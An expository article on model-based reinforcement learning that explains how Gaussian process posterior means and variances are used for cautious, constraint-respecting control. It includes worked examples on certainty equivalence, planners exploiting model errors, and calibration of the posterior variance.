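# Posterior mean and posterior variance in model-based reinforcement learning: using model uncertainty for cautious control

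## Learned models, Gaussian processes and the two numbers they report

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, learns how to act by trying actions and observing the resulting rewards or penalties. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and action. The agent uses these predictions to choose its actions. Some dynamics models return a single prediction for each input, but a Gaussian process, the main kind of model in this subject, returns two numbers. The posterior mean is the average prediction given the data, and the posterior variance measures how much uncertainty about the function remains at that input. A controller can plan with the mean alone or with both. The choice matters most early in learning, when data are scarce, and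 on machines that a bad action can damage.

### The model-based loop

The agent acts for a while, at first more or less at random, and records what happens. It fits a dynamics model to the records, uses the model to plan or to improve its policy (its rule for acting), and tries the result in the real environment, which produces new records for the next round. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts this loop at the centre of model-based methods. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) presents PILCO, an influential version that uses a Gaussian process as the model. After each trial on the real system, PILCO refits the model to all the data so far and then uses it to search for a better policy.

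*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy problem in which a car must reach a target position across bumpy ground of unknown shape without exceeding a speed of 0.6.

- The state, $s$, is everything about the system that matters for predicting what comes next. For the car it is position and velocity.
- The action, $a$, is what the controller sets at each step, here a single drive input between −8 and 8.
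- A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions.
- The cost, $c(s,a)$, is a number charged at every step: five times the squared distance to the target, plus 0.01 times the squared input. Much of the literature maximises a reward instead, which is the same thing with the sign flipped.
- A rollout is a sequence of states and actions under a policy. It can be real, or it can come from the dynamics model, by feeding each predicted state back in as the next input.

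The cost covers one step only. An action can be cheap now and ruinous ten steps later, so most methods also need a value function, $V^\pi(s)$, the expected total future cost from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. It satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[c(s,a) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that gives later costs less weight. The expectation is over the randomness in the policy and the environment.

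Policy iteration, as described in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), uses this recursion to find good policies by alternating between two steps. Policy evaluation starts from an arbitrary guess at the value of every state and applies the recursion repeatedly until the values stop changing. Policy improvement then picks, in each state, the action with the best sum of immediate cost and discounted value of the next state. The new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state, and if it is no better in any state, the old one was already optimal. This guarantee requires the true transition probabilities, but with a learned model both steps use estimates of them.

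In model predictive control (MPC), the controller plans over a limited number of future steps, applies only the first action, observes the resulting state, and plans again. It therefore doesn't need a policy that covers every state in advance. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) reviews the many MPC controllers that use a Gaussian process to model some or all of the dynamics. Replanning corrects a good deal of model error because every new plan starts from a measured state, but it can't undo an action that has already caused an accident.

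*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) lists four families of methods that use a learned model: planning in the model at each step, differentiating through its rollouts to adjust a policy, using rollouts to improve value estimates, and generating artificial training data for an otherwise model-free learner. All four query the model at states and actions the agent hasn't tried, because the model's purpose is to let the agent try them without acting in the world.

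### Gaussian process regression

To learn dynamics from data is to fit a curve (or rather a surface) through noisy points. Let the input $x = (s,a)$ combine state and action. Deisenroth and colleagues take as the output $y$ the change in the state over one step, and train a separate Gaussian process for each component of the state, so a car with a position and a velocity needs two. For a single component, each of the $n$ recorded transitions gives

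$$y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_n^2)$$

where $f$ is the unknown function and $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance, the scatter that would remain if the agent repeated exactly the same action in exactly the same state.

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Before any data arrive it is a prior: the values of $f$ at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, usually with mean zero. The covariances come from the kernel, a function $k(x,x')$ that fixes how strongly the values at two inputs go together. The usual choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

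$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ sets how far the function's values typically lie from zero. The lengthscale $\ell$ sets how quickly the correlation between function values falls as their inputs move apart. The correlation is 0.61 for inputs one lengthscale apart and 0.01 for inputs three lengthscales apart. Deisenroth and colleagues give each input dimension its own lengthscale, so the dynamics can vary quickly with velocity, for example, and slowly with position.

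Learning is then a matter of conditioning. The noisy observations and the unknown value $f(x)$ at a new input are jointly Gaussian under the prior, and once the observations are in, the ordinary rule for conditional Gaussian distributions gives the posterior mean $\mu(x)$ and the posterior variance $\sigma^2(x)$:

$$\mu(x) = k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

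In these formulas, $y$ is the list of observed outputs, and $K$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. The vector $k_*$ contains the kernel values between the new input and each training input. The term $\sigma_n^2 I$ adds the noise variance to the diagonal of $K$, so the fit does not have to match every measurement exactly.

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed outputs, with weights that depend on how close the new input is to each training input and on how much the training inputs overlap. The variance is the prior variance, $k(x,x)$, minus a second term that gives the reduction in uncertainty due to the data. Far from all the data, every entry of $k_*$ is close to zero, so the mean returns to the prior mean and the variance stays close to the prior variance.

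The variance formula contains the training inputs but not the observed outputs. With the kernel and noise level fixed, a wildly surprising measurement reduces the variance exactly as much as a dull one does. Surprise can enter only through the hyperparameters ($\sigma_f^2$, $\ell$ and $\sigma_n^2$), which practitioners usually choose by maximising the probability of the observed outputs under the prior. This amounts to minimising

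$$y^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y + \log\det(K + \sigma_n^2 I)$$

The first term is large when the outputs are implausible under the chosen prior. The second term penalises a prior so loose that almost any outputs would be plausible. Scampicchio and colleagues warn that this objective is non-convex and that gradient-based optimisers can stop at poor local minima. This is one of several reasons the variance may be wrong.

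Schoellig and colleagues note that the computation needed to fit a GP typically grows with the cube of the number of data points. Large systems therefore tend to use neural networks. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe the most common design, a probabilistic ensemble, which consists of several networks trained on resampled versions of the same data. Each network predicts a mean and a covariance for the next state.

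The posterior mean $\mu(x)$ can also be derived without a Bayesian interpretation. Kernel regression, which fits a function to the data while penalising complexity, gives the same curve when the penalty matches the noise variance. But as Scampicchio and colleagues point out, it has no built-in description of the estimate's uncertainty. An engineer who fits a GP and passes only $\mu(x)$ to the planner is in effect using kernel regression.

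### One observation, three predictions

The smallest possible case can be worked by hand. Take one-dimensional inputs, a squared-exponential kernel with unit variance and lengthscale 1, a noise variance of 0.01, and one observation, $y = 1$ at $x = 0$. The matrix $K + \sigma_n^2 I$ is then just the number 1.01, and the formulas reduce to

$$\mu(x) = \frac{k(x,0)}{1.01}, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = 1 - \frac{k(x,0)^2}{1.01}$$

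| Input $x$ | Kernel value $k(x,0)$ | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation, sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

At $x = 0$, the mean is slightly below the measured value because noise may have made the measurement too high. Half a lengthscale away, the mean has barely changed, but sigma is almost five times as large. At $x = 3$, sigma is back at its prior value of 1.00, and a band of two standard deviations on either side of the mean runs from about −2 to 2.

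The mean of 0.01 at $x = 3$ just reflects the prior, but a planner that receives only the mean cannot distinguish it from a prediction based on a measurement there. If the agent had also measured $y = 0.01$ at $x = 3$, the posterior mean there would still be 0.01 to two decimal places, but sigma would be 0.10 instead of 1.00.

The problem is worse when $x$ and $y$ are physical quantities, such as a car's steering input and the resulting change of heading. The mean at $x = 3$ then predicts that turning the wheel hard will barely turn the car, although nobody has tried it yet. Any model that has a zero prior mean and predicts changes of state behaves this way. Deisenroth and colleagues note that, away from the training data, such a model predicts that the state stays constant rather than falling back to zero.

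Both columns also depend on the lengthscale. With $\ell = 3$ in place of 1, the same single observation gives a mean of 0.60 and a sigma of 0.80 at $x = 3$, because the prior now assumes a stronger correlation between distant points. Schoellig and colleagues show the same behaviour in their toy car example, where a GP fitted to noisy measurements of ground height has wider uncertainty bounds over a stretch with no measurements, and where badly chosen kernel hyperparameters can make the predictions overconfident.

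### Uncertainty that data can reduce, and noise

The $\sigma$ in the table measures uncertainty about the function $f$ and excludes measurement noise. To predict a new noisy observation, we add the noise variance to $\sigma^2(x)$, as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains in its treatment of GP regression. The variances add because the function value and the noise are independent Gaussian variables. In the one-point example, the total variance is $\sigma^2(x) + 0.01$. At $x = 0$, the two variances are almost equal, and the noise raises the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.14. At $x = 3$, the noise makes no visible difference.

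Uncertainty from lack of data is called epistemic, and randomness in the environment is called aleatoric. An agent deciding where to collect data should use only the epistemic variance $\sigma^2(x)$, since more data from a noisy but thoroughly explored region would add little. A planner that must keep the next state inside a limit needs the sum of this and the noise variance, at least when the noise disturbs the motion and isn't just sensor error. Papers differ on whether the variance they report includes the noise. Deisenroth and colleagues write the noise variance into the kernel, so a reader has to check what their predictive variance includes.

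A standard GP uses one noise variance for the whole input space, which is a strong assumption for a system like a walking robot. In the more flexible ensembles that Frauenknecht and colleagues describe, each network predicts its own covariance at each state and action. This covariance represents aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement among the networks represents epistemic uncertainty.

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the class of model. If a car slips at apparently random moments, a model that doesn't include how wet the road is must treat the slipping as noise, but a richer model could explain much of it.

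How much sigma falls with more data depends on where the data are collected. In the one-point example, a hundred measurements at $x = 0$ lower sigma there from 0.10 to 0.01. They lower it only from 0.48 to 0.47 at $x = 0.5$, and it stays at 1.00 at $x = 3$. A single measurement at $x = 3$ would lower sigma there to 0.10.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a sharper version of this. The construction has two regions and a hidden bit. Every training point comes from the first region, where the labels are fair coin flips whatever the bit is. In the second region the label equals the bit. No amount of data from the first region reduces the uncertainty about the second, but one observation from the second removes it completely. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on how the data are collected, and distinguishes uncertainty that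 more samples of the same kind can reduce from uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can reduce. The proof assumes i.i.d. sampling, but the point carries over fairly directly to a learning agent, because one that stays with familiar actions mostly gets more data of the kind it already has.

### What "safety" means here

Safety has a narrower meaning in this literature than in everyday speech. A system is safe if, at every step, it respects the limits the designer has set on its states and actions, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance from a wall. Schoellig and colleagues stress that checking the limits one moment at a time isn't enough, since a state can satisfy all of them and still make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a car heading towards a wall ten metres away at 30 metres per second hasn't hit anything yet, but if its brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per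 second squared, it needs about 56 metres to stop and can't avoid the collision.

A safe controller therefore has to keep the system inside a set of states from which it can keep respecting the limits indefinitely. Control theorists call a set forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. Frauenknecht and colleagues apply the same idea to actions. They call an action viable when it keeps the system safe and unviable when it eventually leads to failure, even if not at the next step.

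The requirement also covers the learning period. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) distinguishes safe exploration from safe reinforcement learning in general by requiring every intermediate policy to be safe, as well as the final one. In its setting, the agent also can't halt an interaction just before something goes wrong, which is roughly the situation of a drone in the air.

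Some researchers use a weaker standard. In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer assigns a cost to violations and requires only that the expected total stay below a budget. This allows some crashes, as long as the average is acceptable. Frauenknecht and colleagues consider this insufficient for many applications, and it is hard to disagree when there is only one expensive robot.

The stricter standard is hard to apply because which states are recoverable depends on the dynamics, which the agent is still learning. If the controller works out the recoverable set from the posterior mean alone, the set will be wrong wherever the mean is wrong. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by drawing a finite set of dynamics models consistent with the uncertainty and enforcing the constraints across all of them jointly. The paper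 proves that, under regularity conditions, the agent stays safe throughout learning with high probability. A model learned from finite, noisy data can't make safety certain, and even the high-probability guarantee holds only if the stated uncertainty accounts for the errors that actually occur.

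## What is lost when planning uses only the posterior mean

A planner that receives only the posterior mean acts as if the learned model were the true one. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence. It is simple and cheap, and for one important class of problems it is optimal. Elsewhere it has four separate costs:

- If the cost function is nonlinear, the cost of the average outcome differs from the average cost.
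- The probability of crossing a limit depends on the spread of the prediction as well as its centre.
- An optimiser looks for plans with a low predicted cost, and some plans have one only because the model is wrong about them.
- Far from the data, the mean is still a definite number, and it often looks harmless.

Nonlinear costs and limits cause problems even when the mean is exactly right. The other two problems arise because the mean is wrong in some places, and the mean alone doesn't indicate where.

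### A choice between two actions

Suppose a machine has two available actions. Its position after the next step should be as low as possible, and it must not exceed 1.0. The model's predictions are Gaussian:

| Action | Predicted position | Sigma | Margin to the limit, in sigmas | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | about 3 in 10 million |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | about 16% |

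A planner that uses only the predicted positions chooses B, because 0.4 is lower than 0.5 and both are well below the limit. But B is roughly half a million times as likely as A to cross the limit. The chance of crossing depends on the margin divided by sigma, and this planner doesn't use sigma.

If the cost is simply the position, the limit is the only reason to prefer A, since B really does have the lower expected cost. Now drop the limit and let the cost be the squared distance from a target at zero. For a prediction with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

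$$\mathbb{E}[x^2] = \mu^2 + \sigma^2$$

The expected cost is 0.26 for A and 0.52 for B, so A is better. Squaring the means alone gives 0.25 for A and 0.16 for B, which makes B look better. The toy car from the previous section has the same kind of cost, five times the squared distance to its target, so the variance of each prediction adds $5\sigma^2$ to the expected cost. A planner that uses only the mean omits this term.

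Spread can also make the expected cost lower. PILCO uses a saturating cost, which is zero at the target and levels off at 1 far away:

$$c(x) = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{d(x)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)$$

Here $d(x)$ is the distance to the target and $\sigma_c$ sets the width of the low-cost region. Deisenroth and colleagues set $\sigma_c$ to 0.25 metres for their cart-pole task. At that width, a prediction centred one metre from the target has an expected cost of 0.9997 with no spread and 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres, because part of the wider distribution reaches the target. For a prediction centred on the target, the same standard deviation raises the expected cost from 0 to 0.62. The mean-only cost can therefore be too high or too low, so no fixed correction to it would work.

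Limits are probably the more serious problem in practice. A planner that gains by moving towards a limit will usually move right up to it. If it puts the predicted mean exactly on the limit, a Gaussian prediction has a 50% chance of crossing, whatever its standard deviation. *Tractable Stochastic Hybrid Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Processes for Repetitive Tasks* (D'Souza, Pant and Fischmeister, 2025) addresses this problem for systems such as a vehicle that drives over asphalt, wet ground and snow. Its controller must respect its limits with a chosen probability, so it shrinks the allowed region according to the predicted covariance. The objective, however, uses only the predicted mean, because more complex objectives often bring only marginal improvements.

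### Plans that the model overrates

Gammelli and colleagues warn that errors in a learned model are especially harmful inside an optimisation process. This is because a planner compares many candidate plans and keeps the one with the lowest predicted cost. That plan may be good, or the model may have underestimated its cost.

If every candidate has a true cost of 10, and the model's estimates have independent Gaussian errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the lowest predicted cost among 10 candidates averages about 8.5. With 100 candidates it falls to about 7.5, and with 1,000 to about 6.8. The true cost is still 10, so searching more candidates only widens the gap between predicted and true cost.

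A Gaussian process has some protection against this. If its prior is right, the posterior mean is the correct average over all the functions that could have produced the data, even at an input the planner chose, because the planner chose it using the same data. But the protection covers only one-step predictions of the function itself, not a nonlinear cost or a rollout that feeds each predicted mean back in as the next input. It also requires a good prior, and an agent early in learning has usually fitted the hyperparameters to very few points.

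Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect in neural network models that predict future visual features and are used to plan towards a goal image. The most common planner in their tests runs for 30 rounds. In each round, it samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and concentrates the next round of samples around those. The researchers executed the current plan in a simulator after every round, which showed whether further search was helping.

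On the Wall task, where the agent must get through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds. It then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost 14% to 68% of their solved problems this way, and the other six lost at most 8%. Exploitation is therefore common in these models, but some planners seem to avoid it almost entirely.

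Restricting the planner to actions within the range of the training data lowered the loss on Wall from 52% to 37%, but it made no difference on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. Only 3% of the planned actions on Cube were outside that range before the restriction, and the failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

Tian and colleagues also tried to identify the failing plans from the model's predictions. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did this no better than chance, because the planner had searched for actions whose predicted result looked like the goal, and a wrong prediction can still be a familiar state. This is a reason to measure uncertainty at the input to each prediction, as a GP does, rather than check whether the predicted outcome looks normal.

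Even the variance at the input would not reveal some of these errors. On Wall, the failing plans exploited position labels in the training data that did not match the images. A GP's variance formula does not depend on the observed outputs, so a GP trained on such data could make wrong predictions with low variance.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the problem a formal definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of policy $\pi$, measured in reward, and $\hat J(\pi)$ its value under the learned model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

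$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

The paper proves that if policies may change over time, every learned model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true environment does or gives them all the same value. It also gives a similar result for other large sets of policies.

This standard is demanding because the two policies may be almost equally good, and an optimiser may never find them. The paper therefore defines a relaxed version that tolerates small reversals, and derives a planning horizon within which larger ones can't occur. The impossibility result applies to any imperfect transition model, including one that averages over a posterior. Planning with the variance therefore can't rule out exploitation, but it can make a plan less attractive when its predicted advantage depends on a guess.

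### Definite answers without data

*PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) points out that many different functions fit a small data set. A method that picks one of them makes essentially arbitrary predictions once a rollout leaves the region covered by the data, and it treats those predictions as certain.

Far from their training data, the GPs described earlier predict that nothing changes, which is an arbitrary answer. Suppose the toy car is travelling at 0.5, just under its speed limit of 0.6, and the training data contain only small inputs. For a full input of 8, far outside that range, the mean predicts that the speed will stay at 0.5. Each predicted state is the same as the one before, so the rollout stays at 0.5 and never reaches the limit. The separate GP for position also predicts no change, so the rollout keeps the car in one place even though its predicted speed is 0.5.

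The mean-only planner predicts a speed of 0.5, which is 0.1 below the limit. If the standard deviation of the change in speed is 0.3 at that input, the chance of exceeding the limit on the next step is about 37%.

A planner won't usually pick an untried action for its benefits, because the predicted benefit is zero. It will pick one when staying in the current state looks better than the result of every familiar action. For example, if every input the car has tried would take it over the speed limit, the planner will pick an untried input that seems to leave the speed unchanged.

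### Schneider's cart and pole

Schneider (1996), in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, compared the two ways of planning on a simulated cart with a pole balanced on top. The task was to move the cart to a target as quickly as possible without dropping the pole, with a penalty of one million for dropping it.

Schneider first designed a simple controller from a linear model of 20 data points. It could bring the cart in from a distance of 10, but the cart crashed when it started further away. Schneider then ran the controller close to the target, with random noise added to its actions, and recorded 50 data points. Schneider used these points to fit a nonlinear model, Bayesian locally weighted regression, which gives nearby data more weight and returns a distribution for every prediction. As with a GP, these distributions are wide where data are scarce.

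Both planners computed a value function on a grid of states by repeated updates. The first used the model's best guess of the next state, $\hat f(s,a)$:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \min_a \left[c(s,a) + V(\hat f(s,a))\right]$$

The second averaged over the model's whole distribution for the next state $s'$:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \min_a \left[c(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')]\right]$$

The best-guess planner moved the cart safely from a distance of 12, hardly further than the linear controller had, and crashed from 17. Schneider traced the failure to the planned path, which included pole angles and angular velocities far from those in the data. The planner that averaged over the distribution used the same 50 points and succeeded from 17. It kept the pole within 0.13 radians (about 7 degrees) of vertical, and the cart rolled well past the target instead of braking sharply.

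The controller is cautious because a 1% chance of dropping the pole adds 10,000 to the expected cost, while the total cost of the first run was 12,393. Any action whose range of predicted outcomes includes failure therefore has a high expected cost, even if its mean predicted outcome is safe.

Schneider refitted the model with the new data after each run, and each controller was less cautious than the last. The cost from the same starting point fell to 7,114 with 221 data points and 6,270 with 272, and no controller dropped the pole. The experiment covers one simulated task with one cost figure per trial, so it is weak evidence of how reliable the method is. But the comparison is clean because both planners used the same data, model and penalty.

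### PILCO without the variance

In a more drastic test, Deisenroth and colleagues kept the posterior mean of PILCO's GP model but discarded the model uncertainty when predicting ahead. They still propagated uncertainty about the starting state by moment matching, as in the full method. The task was to swing a hanging pendulum upright by moving the cart it hangs from, and then to balance it. Learning succeeded 94.52% of the time with the full GP and never with the mean alone.

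Their explanation is that random actions in the early trials rarely bring the pendulum anywhere near upright, so the model has to extrapolate to the states that matter most. Without the uncertainty, the model's long predictions become essentially arbitrary trajectories that don't come close to the target. The policy gradients, which are the slopes the optimiser uses to adjust the policy, then vanish.

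The saturating cost shows how this can happen. One metre from the target, the cost is almost flat, so moving the mean of a prediction without spread towards the target lowers the cost at a rate of only about 0.005 per metre. With a sigma of 0.6, part of the distribution already overlaps the low-cost region, so the rate rises to about 0.28, some fifty times as large, which gives the optimiser a usable gradient.

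The 0% result shows that the mean-only version failed to learn the task, not that it was dangerous. The task has no obstacle to hit and no limit to break, so a controller that never gets the pendulum upright does no damage. The result may also depend on using this cost function with a gradient-based search. A wider cost function or a different optimiser might well have got the mean-only version above 0%. Schneider's crash is more relevant evidence that ignoring uncertainty leads to accidents, although it comes from a much smaller experiment.

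### When the mean is enough

There is a good case for planning with the mean alone. Building on work by Herbert Simon, Theil (1957) showed in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* that, under certain conditions, a planner can find the best first action under uncertainty by replacing every uncertain quantity with its mean. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, give the modern form of these conditions as a quadratic objective, linear dynamics and Gaussian noise.

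The reason is easy to see in one dimension. Let the dynamics be $s' = Fs + Ga + w$, where $F$ and $G$ are known numbers and $w$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2$. The cost is $qs^2 + ra^2$, and the value function has the form $V(s) = Ps^2 + p$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[V(s')] = P(Fs + Ga)^2 + P\sigma_w^2 + p$$

The noise adds $P\sigma_w^2$ whatever the action is. It makes the future more expensive, but it doesn't change which action is best.

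Hansen and Sargent stress that the decision maker in this theorem knows the model and is uncertain only about the noise. A learner's position is different. Suppose $G$, the effect of the action, is an estimate with mean $\hat G$ and variance $v_G$, and keep everything else fixed for a single step. The expectation now contains an extra term, $Pv_Ga^2$, which grows with the size of the action. The best action becomes

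$$a = -\frac{PF\hat G}{r + P(\hat G^2 + v_G)}\,s$$

The certainty-equivalent action is the same expression without $v_G$. If $r$ is negligible and the standard deviation of $G$ is half its mean, the best action is 80% of the certainty-equivalent one. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the best action is 50% of it. In dual control, the theory of controlling a system while learning about it, this restraint is called caution. It appears even though the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, because uncertainty about $G$ makes the variance of the next state depend on the action.

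The correction shrinks quickly as the estimates improve. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves that, for linear systems with estimated coefficients, the certainty-equivalent controller's cost exceeds the optimal cost by at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$, once the estimation error $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The bound for an earlier robust controller, designed to tolerate model error, was proportional to $\varepsilon$. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore cuts the first bound to a hundredth and the second only to a tenth.

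The robust controller does better when the estimates are less accurate. Mania and colleagues note that $\varepsilon$ must be much smaller for theory to guarantee that the certainty-equivalent controller stabilises the system than for the robust controller. *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2017) reports the same trade-off in its experiments. After 60 rollouts, the controller built on the estimates alone stabilised the true system in only about 80 of 100 instances, though when it did, it often outperformed the robust controllers. That failure rate might be acceptable in a simulation that can be reset, but probably not for someone who owns a single drone.

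Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, extended the case to agents that learn while they operate. They measured regret, the total extra cost compared with the best linear controller for the true system. When random noise is added to a certainty-equivalent controller's actions, its regret grows with the square root of time, and they proved that no algorithm can achieve a better rate. More sophisticated exploration therefore gains very little in this setting. They note that the same naive exploration can be exponentially inefficient in general reinforcement learning problems, so the result is specific to linear control.

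The guarantee for certainty-equivalent control also requires estimates that are close enough to the truth. Given an upper bound on the estimation error, the learner can check whether the certainty-equivalent controller will stabilise the real system, so it needs a measure of its uncertainty to decide when planning with the mean alone is safe.

### Where the assumptions fail

A quadratic cost doesn't fit a hard limit such as a wall, because a crash doesn't get gradually worse with distance past the wall. The probability of reaching the wall also depends on sigma. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) examines linear systems with constraints and finds that certainty equivalence is still optimal for a one-step horizon, but for longer horizons only in part of the state space. With constraints, the value function is no longer a single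 quadratic, so noise can push the state into a region where the function has different curvature, and the size of that effect depends on the action.

With few data, the estimation error is too large for the theorems of Mania and colleagues and of Simchowitz and Foster to apply. A robot has few data in its first trials, when it is most likely to damage itself. The constants are also large. Simchowitz and Foster's bound on the extra cost contains the factor $142\|P\|^8$, where $\|P\|$ measures the size of the optimal value function. For $\|P\| = 2$ this factor is about 36,000. Real performance may be far better than the bound, but the bound is little help in deciding whether 50 data points are enough.

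When dynamics are nonlinear, data from one region need not show how the system behaves in another. A linear system has the same coefficients everywhere, so gentle movements near the target also reveal how it will respond to violent ones far away. The error of a GP with a short lengthscale can be tiny near the data and large one metre away, so there is no single $\varepsilon$ to use in the theorems. Schneider's 50 points came from gentle movements, but the best-guess planner used them to plan a violent one.

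### When a penalty on uncertainty backfires

A planner that accounts for model uncertainty isn't always safer than one that uses only the mean. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot crossing a ten-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it observed only partially through a distance sensor. The planner compared 50 candidate action sequences and could add a penalty for disagreement among the networks of an ensemble. The robot collided in 26% of episodes without the penalty, 30% with a penalty weight of 1, and 34% with a weight of 5.

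In this arena, disagreement among the networks was only weakly correlated with collisions (about 0.11). Penalising disagreement pushed the robot towards places where its movements were predictable, and in narrow corridors some of those places were close to obstacles. When Wang penalised predicted closeness to an obstacle instead, with the same model and planner, collisions fell to 1%.

The two-action example helps explain the difference. Action B is dangerous because its sigma is large compared with its margin. If the limit were at 10 instead of 1.0, the margin would be 16 sigmas and B would be safe, but a penalty on sigma alone would be the same. The probability of crossing the limit depends on both sigma and the margin, while the penalty in Wang's experiment used only the uncertainty. Wang restricts the finding to partially observed settings with abrupt costs such as collisions, and reports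 that uncertainty penalties give more sensible results when the agent can observe the whole state and the dynamics are smooth.

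## How far the posterior variance can be trusted

A planner that uses sigma relies on it being about as large as the model's actual errors, a property called calibration. The GP formulas give a calibrated sigma if the true function behaves like a typical draw from the prior. But an engineer chose the prior or an optimiser fitted it, and on a real machine it is always somewhat wrong. The variance can then be far too small without the formulas showing it.

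### Same inputs, same variance

With a fixed kernel, the variance formula does not use the measured values, so two very different data sets can give the same sigma. Suppose the toy car measures the height of the ground at the same five positions in two landscapes. The heights rise gently in one and jump between high and low in the other. The two posterior means are very different, but sigma is identical everywhere, even between the measured positions, where the jagged ground could be at almost any height.

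Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves*, give a bound that makes this explicit. If the kernel depends only on distance and falls as the distance grows, then

$$\sigma^2(x) \le k(0) - \frac{k(\rho)^2}{k(0) + \sigma_n^2/m}$$

where $k(\rho)$ is the kernel value at distance $\rho$, and $m$ is the number of training inputs within that distance of $x$. No measured value appears in it. With unit prior variance, lengthscale 1 and noise variance 0.01, ten measurements within a tenth of a lengthscale guarantee a sigma of about 0.10 or less.

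### A lengthscale that is too long

Measured values can affect sigma only through the fitted hyperparameters, and this effect is unreliable when there are few data. For example, if two measurements, at $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, are both zero, with the same prior variance and noise as before, the posterior mean halfway between them is zero even if the true function has a bump of height 1 there.

| Lengthscale | Sigma at $x = 1$ | Error of the mean, in sigmas |
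|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 9.3 |

With the shorter lengthscale, the bump fits inside a band of two sigmas. With the longer one, the GP treats it as practically impossible.

Maximising the likelihood picks the wrong row, lengthscale 3. Two zeros are about 1.6 times as probable under lengthscale 3 as under lengthscale 1, because a smoother function is more likely to give equal readings. This is very weak evidence, but acting on it cuts sigma by a factor of more than five. If the readings had been 1 and −1, they would have been about 23 times as probable under the shorter lengthscale, and refitting would have widened the band. Refitting can therefore detect a jagged function only if the measurements happen to reveal it.

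In *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021) propose computing a range that contains the true lengthscale with, for example, 95% probability, instead of a single best lengthscale. They then calculate sigma with the shortest lengthscale in the range, so uncertainty grows faster away from the data.

They compared this with a standard GP and with a fully Bayesian GP, which averages over many plausible hyperparameters. The table gives the share of test points outside the band on four data sets:

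| Data set and number of training points | Standard GP | Fully Bayesian GP | Shortest plausible lengthscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality, 200 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Mauna Loa CO₂, 50 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Boston house prices, 50 | 41% | 36% | 19% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 850 | 98% | 76% | 8% |

The band extended $\sqrt{2}$ standard deviations on each side of the mean, so about 16% of outputs would fall outside it if the predictions were Gaussian and calibrated. The standard GP's band was too wide on the wine data and far too narrow on the robot arm data. More data did not help on the arm, where 97% of test outputs still fell outside the band with 10,000 training points. Some of those misses may come from noise, because the test compares noisy outputs with a band that covers only uncertainty about the function. Even so, just 1% of outputs fell outside the repaired band.

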